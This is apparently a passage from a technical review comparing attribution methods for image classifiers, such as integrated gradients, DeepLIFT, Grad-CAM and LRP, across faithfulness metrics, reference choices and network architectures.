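| Metric | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | Gradient-times-input | Grad-CAM | Occlusion | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| Pixel flipping | 10 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 16 | 14 |
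| Region perturbation | 6 | 11 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 15 |
| Insertion | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| IROF | 6 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| ROAD | 12 | 14 | 15 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Mean over 11 faithfulness metrics | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 12.5 |

Grad-CAM and two of its relatives took the top three places on IROF, which removes whole segments of the image, but came 12th to 14th on deletion. Removing whole segments suits maps that mark regions, while ROAD's interpolation can fill the small gaps left when a method's ranking scatters the removed pixels. Occlusion, which also scores regions, came 15th on deletion but third on region perturbation.

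Similar tests can give different rankings. Deletion and pixel flipping both remove the top-ranked pixels first, yet integrated gradients came first on one and tenth on the other.

Grad-CAM ranked only 11th on insertion here, so its advantage when pixels are restored is not universal. That advantage also disappeared on most of the ten medical image sets that Kowsar and colleagues tested. On two of the sets, ResNet-50 assigned nearly every image to one class. Integrated gradients beat Grad-CAM on insertion in seven of the other eight sets and on deletion in six.

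Medical evidence is often diffuse, as Kowsar and colleagues point out, so a few large blobs may miss much of it. Two of the three datasets that Klein and colleagues used, retinal scans and aerial photographs, also lack a single central object. Diffuse evidence would explain both exceptions, but neither study varied how diffuse it was while keeping the network and the test fixed.

### One reference or several

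Gradient-times-input beat integrated gradients on deletion in all six combinations of dataset and network that Kavak and Wachinger tested. On ImageNet, gradient-times-input scored 0.086 on ResNet-50 and 0.269 on PVT-v2-B2, compared with 0.123 and 0.344 for integrated gradients (lower is better). This is surprising because gradient-times-input assumes a constant slope, an assumption that integrated gradients avoids.

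However, the two methods used different references, so the result compares references as well as methods. Because pixel values ran from −1 to 1, multiplying by the value implicitly measured from mid-grey. Integrated gradients measured from black, which is further from the mean colour that replaced the masked pixels.

Kakati and Puhan's test removes this difference. Both gradient-times-input and one version of integrated gradients measured from the mean colour. Integrated gradients scored 0.42 on the smaller network, VMamba-T, and 0.49 on the larger, VMamba-B, while gradient-times-input scored 0.12 and −0.06. Gradient-times-input did little or no better than a random ordering on either network, with positive scores on 51% of images for VMamba-T and 46% for VMamba-B.

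The advantage of averaging over references appears in more studies:

- Klein and colleagues gave integrated gradients and DeepLIFT the same mean rank, 7.5, over 11 faithfulness metrics. Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over several references, had a mean rank of 5.9. DeepSHAP, which does the same for DeepLIFT, had the best of all, 4.8.
- Kavak and Wachinger's improvement on deletion from using 16 noise references instead of one also appeared on insertion, which rose from 0.347 to 0.458.
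- In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on most ImageNet photographs, though not on most MNIST digits.

The cost of averaging rises with the number of references: 16 references with 100 steps each need about 1,600 gradient evaluations per image.

Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because it also did well when they measured how stable the maps were. On faithfulness alone, their image results favour DeepSHAP.

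### Straight and generated paths

Some recent versions of integrated gradients use a generative model to avoid the dimmed, unnatural images on the straight path from a black image to the photograph. The model converts the photograph into noise and then reverses the process, and the method adds up the gradients along that route. This changes both the reference image and the path, so a better score could come from either change or both.

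Kavak and Wachinger separated the two by keeping the generator's noise image as the reference and replacing the generated path with a straight line. They did this with the flow-matching model PixelDiT and an older diffusion model from OpenAI.

| Path and reference | PixelDiT, deletion / insertion | Diffusion model, deletion / insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Generated path from the image's own noise | 0.136 / 0.335 | 0.156 / 0.320 |
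| Straight path from the same noise | 0.137 / 0.333 | 0.137 / 0.334 |
| Straight path from another image's noise | 0.125 / 0.342 | 0.127 / 0.342 |

With PixelDiT, straightening the path hardly changed either score. Across all nine metrics, 25 of 48 paired tests showed no difference, 10 favoured the straight path and 13 favoured the generated one. Flow matching already tends to produce fairly straight paths, so the diffusion model, whose paths curve more, is a stronger test. With that model, the straight path did better in 33 of 48 tests and worse in three.

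Noise made from a different photograph gave better deletion scores than the image's own noise in every combination. A single draw of ordinary random noise, made without a generator, scored 0.127 on deletion and 0.347 on insertion. Most of the improvement over a black reference therefore came from using noise as the reference.

In principle, the choice of path can change the attributions. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each input a credit of ½. Raising x₁ first and then x₂ gives all the credit to x₂, because x₁ has no effect while x₂ is zero. Completeness fixes the total credit, so changing the path can only move credit between inputs that interact.

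Kavak and Wachinger also compared 16 references with 16 different paths from one reference, using the same amount of computation. Using 16 references did better, with a deletion score of 0.090 against 0.099 and an insertion score of 0.458 against 0.417. This is a single study, and Kavak and Wachinger propose the multi-reference method themselves, but they tested both approaches with the same images and steps. The study covers generators that work on pixels and leaves out methods whose paths run through a compressed representation of the image.

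### DeepLIFT-style rules and LRP

DeepLIFT appears in few comparisons on large networks. Klein and colleagues ranked it just behind integrated gradients on deletion. They built their benchmark on Captum, so it tests DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, not RevealCancel. The ranking fits the close agreement that Ancona and colleagues found between integrated gradients and Rescale.

MambaLIFT, which extends Rescale to the operations in VMamba, had the highest score on both networks with mean-colour replacement. It still scored higher than integrated gradients with the same noise references when the replacement was blur. With mean colour, the 95% interval for this lead was 1.54 to 1.70 on VMamba-T and 1.05 to 1.20 on VMamba-B. With blur, it was 1.18 to 1.34 on VMamba-T and 0.95 to 1.09 on VMamba-B. MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP was much smaller and depended on the replacement.

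Much of MambaLIFT's success comes from the gamma rule, which it takes from LRP. In every convolution, the rule gives extra weight to contributions that have the same sign as the unit's total change, then rescales all contributions to preserve that total. Suppose one input adds 5 to a unit and another subtracts 4, for a net change of 1. With gamma at 0.15, the 5 becomes 5.75 and the sum becomes 1.75. Dividing both contributions by 1.75 gives about 3.29 and −2.29. These still add up to 1, but both are closer to zero than the original 5 and −4, which should reduce noise in the final map.

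Kakati and Puhan's calibration scores on VMamba-T show the effect. Higher is better, and a gamma of 0 switches the rule off.

| Reference | Integrated gradients | MambaLIFT, gamma 0 | MambaLIFT, gamma 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.32 | 2.05 | 3.75 |
| Blurred image | 2.11 | 2.76 | 3.74 |
| Four noise images | 2.52 | 2.79 | 4.10 |

Without the gamma rule, MambaLIFT scored far above integrated gradients with a mean-colour reference but only slightly above it with noise references. Comparing finite changes at each operation therefore seems to protect against a poor reference. With the noise references, adding the gamma rule raised MambaLIFT's score by 1.31, nearly five times its lead over integrated gradients without the rule. The same rule raised MambaLRP's score from 1.89 to 3.85 at its best setting. DeepLIFT's reference-based approach thus accounts for only part of MambaLIFT's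 result.

On VMamba-B, MambaLIFT narrowly beat MambaLRP overall only because it did better when the most relevant pixels were masked first. When the least relevant pixels were masked first, MambaLRP kept the logit slightly higher, with an area under the curve of 7.72 against 7.66. MambaLRP is also much faster. On VMamba-T, it took 0.06 seconds per image, while MambaLIFT took 3.2 seconds with its four references processed together. MambaLIFT is slower partly because it uses higher numerical precision.

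#### Why LRP's results vary so much

LRP came near the bottom on most faithfulness metrics in Klein and colleagues' benchmark but was among the best methods in Anani and colleagues' study. A ranking of LRP is hard to interpret unless the propagation rule is specified, because the name covers many rules. Kakati and Puhan tested a simpler version of LRP alongside MambaLRP, and it scored 0.94 on VMamba-T while MambaLRP scored 3.88. Klein and colleagues used different rules for convolutional networks and transformers because their usual rules failed on transformers.

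Anani and colleagues' test also differs from an ordinary deletion test because it deletes only certified pixels. They added noise to each image 100 times, computed a map each time, and certified the pixels that stayed in the top K% often enough to guarantee their place under small changes to the image. They deleted the pixels certified at the smallest K first.

Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input had almost no certified pixels at the input layer, while LRP and RISE had many. This implies that the test removed different numbers of pixels for different methods, and that part of the steeper drop for LRP and RISE reflects the stability of their maps. Deleting the same number of pixels for each method would make the comparison of faithfulness fairer.

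Another explanation for Grad-CAM's poor result is that its slow drop occurred at the input, where it is not normally used. The study computed every map at both the input and the last spatial layer to treat all methods alike. At the last layer, removing the first group of pixels changed the prediction for most methods, including the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, even though their maps at that layer were grids that located the object no better than chance. Anani and colleagues suspect that deleting a grid of pixels disrupts the image without removing the relevant parts.

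### Signed and absolute rankings

Kavak and Wachinger tested the plain gradient both with its sign and as an absolute value. The signed ranking scored better on deletion in five of six combinations, while the absolute ranking scored better on insertion in five of six. On ResNet-50 with pet photographs, switching from signed to absolute raised the insertion score from 0.177 to 0.396, higher than the 0.299 for integrated gradients with 16 references.

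This is probably because the sign of the gradient often changes between neighbouring pixels. A signed ranking then puts some of an object's pixels first and others last, which leaves scattered holes during deletion and an incomplete object during insertion. Ranking by absolute value keeps these pixels together. The experiment did not measure how scattered the masks were, so this explanation is untested.

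The better choice also depends on the test: absolute values helped gradients in ROAR, while signed maps helped FullGrad turn one digit into another.

### Differences by architecture

Kowsar and colleagues ranked their methods by averaging over all image types and six metrics, including the stability of each map, insertion, deletion and infidelity.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
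| Integrated gradients | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The effect of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of noisy copies of an image, is unsettled on transformers. Kowsar and colleagues suggest that it removes noise from a convolutional network's gradients but harms a transformer's gradients, which already combine information from the whole image. Li and colleagues, however, found that integrated gradients generally beat SmoothGrad, except on vision transformers.

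The contrast between ViT-Base and CLIP is also hard to interpret, because it could come from the patch size, the training or both. Kowsar and colleagues attribute it to CLIP's training on captions, since both networks supposedly use the same architecture with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. But according to the supplement, the ViT-Base network used for ImageNet had patches of 16 by 16.

Some of the average ranks are doubtful too. The main paper gives SmoothGrad an average rank of 2.83 on CLIP with ImageNet and recommends it there, but the supplement gives it 5.50, behind several other methods. Two of the six metrics also have identical scores throughout the supplement, although one measures confidence and the other measures whether the prediction is correct. The separate insertion and deletion scores are therefore a safer guide than the averages.

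Architecture has a clearer effect when a method modifies a component that the network lacks. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass only at ReLUs, but these ImageNet transformers use a smooth nonlinearity, so its deletion and insertion scores on both ViT-Base and CLIP are identical to the plain gradient's. Kavak and Wachinger left it out of their transformer tests for this reason. A benchmark that lists it as a separate method on such networks is probably testing the gradient twice.

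VMamba multiplies activations together, which ordinary gradient rules handle poorly, so methods built for its operations had a large advantage. Grad-CAM depends on what a network's last layers represent, and Klein and colleagues found that the ranks of Grad-CAM and LRP varied more between architectures than those of other methods. They found that rankings otherwise transferred well between networks, which seems to contradict Kowsar and colleagues. The two studies agree that Grad-CAM's results depend on the network, but they combined different metrics and methods.

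The best method can differ even between networks of the same family, so testing a method on one ResNet doesn't establish how well it will do on the others. In the combined score that Li and colleagues used, integrated gradients did well on ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 but not on ResNet-50.

### How far the metrics agree

Klein and colleagues tested whether the 11 faithfulness metrics ranked each method more consistently than random ranks would, in each of nine combinations of network and image dataset. Expected Gradients passed in all nine, Grad-CAM in five, integrated gradients in three, DeepLIFT and gradient-times-input in two each, and occlusion in none. Passing doesn't show that a method is good, since a method that every metric ranked last would also pass.

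Li and colleagues correlated metrics across pairs of methods and models. AOPC had a correlation of only 0.29 with the gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves, even though AOPC is one of the two parts of that gap. AOPC's correlation with infidelity was close to zero. The gap agreed moderately with infidelity; their correlation was −0.44, which is negative because lower infidelity is better.

Rankings also varied from image to image on most metrics in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. Combining many metrics can hide both kinds of disagreement. In Klein and colleagues' results, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM had mean ranks between 7.1 and 8.0, but their ranks on individual metrics ranged from first to 15th.

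Kowsar and colleagues report that infidelity varied little between methods while the stability of the maps varied a lot, and conclude that the methods differ mainly in stability. However, they rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before computing the metrics, which keeps the order of the pixels but discards the size and sign of the attributions. Infidelity depends on both, so the narrow range of infidelity scores, from 0.075 to 0.090 on ResNet-50 with ImageNet, may reflect the rescaling more than any similarity between the methods.
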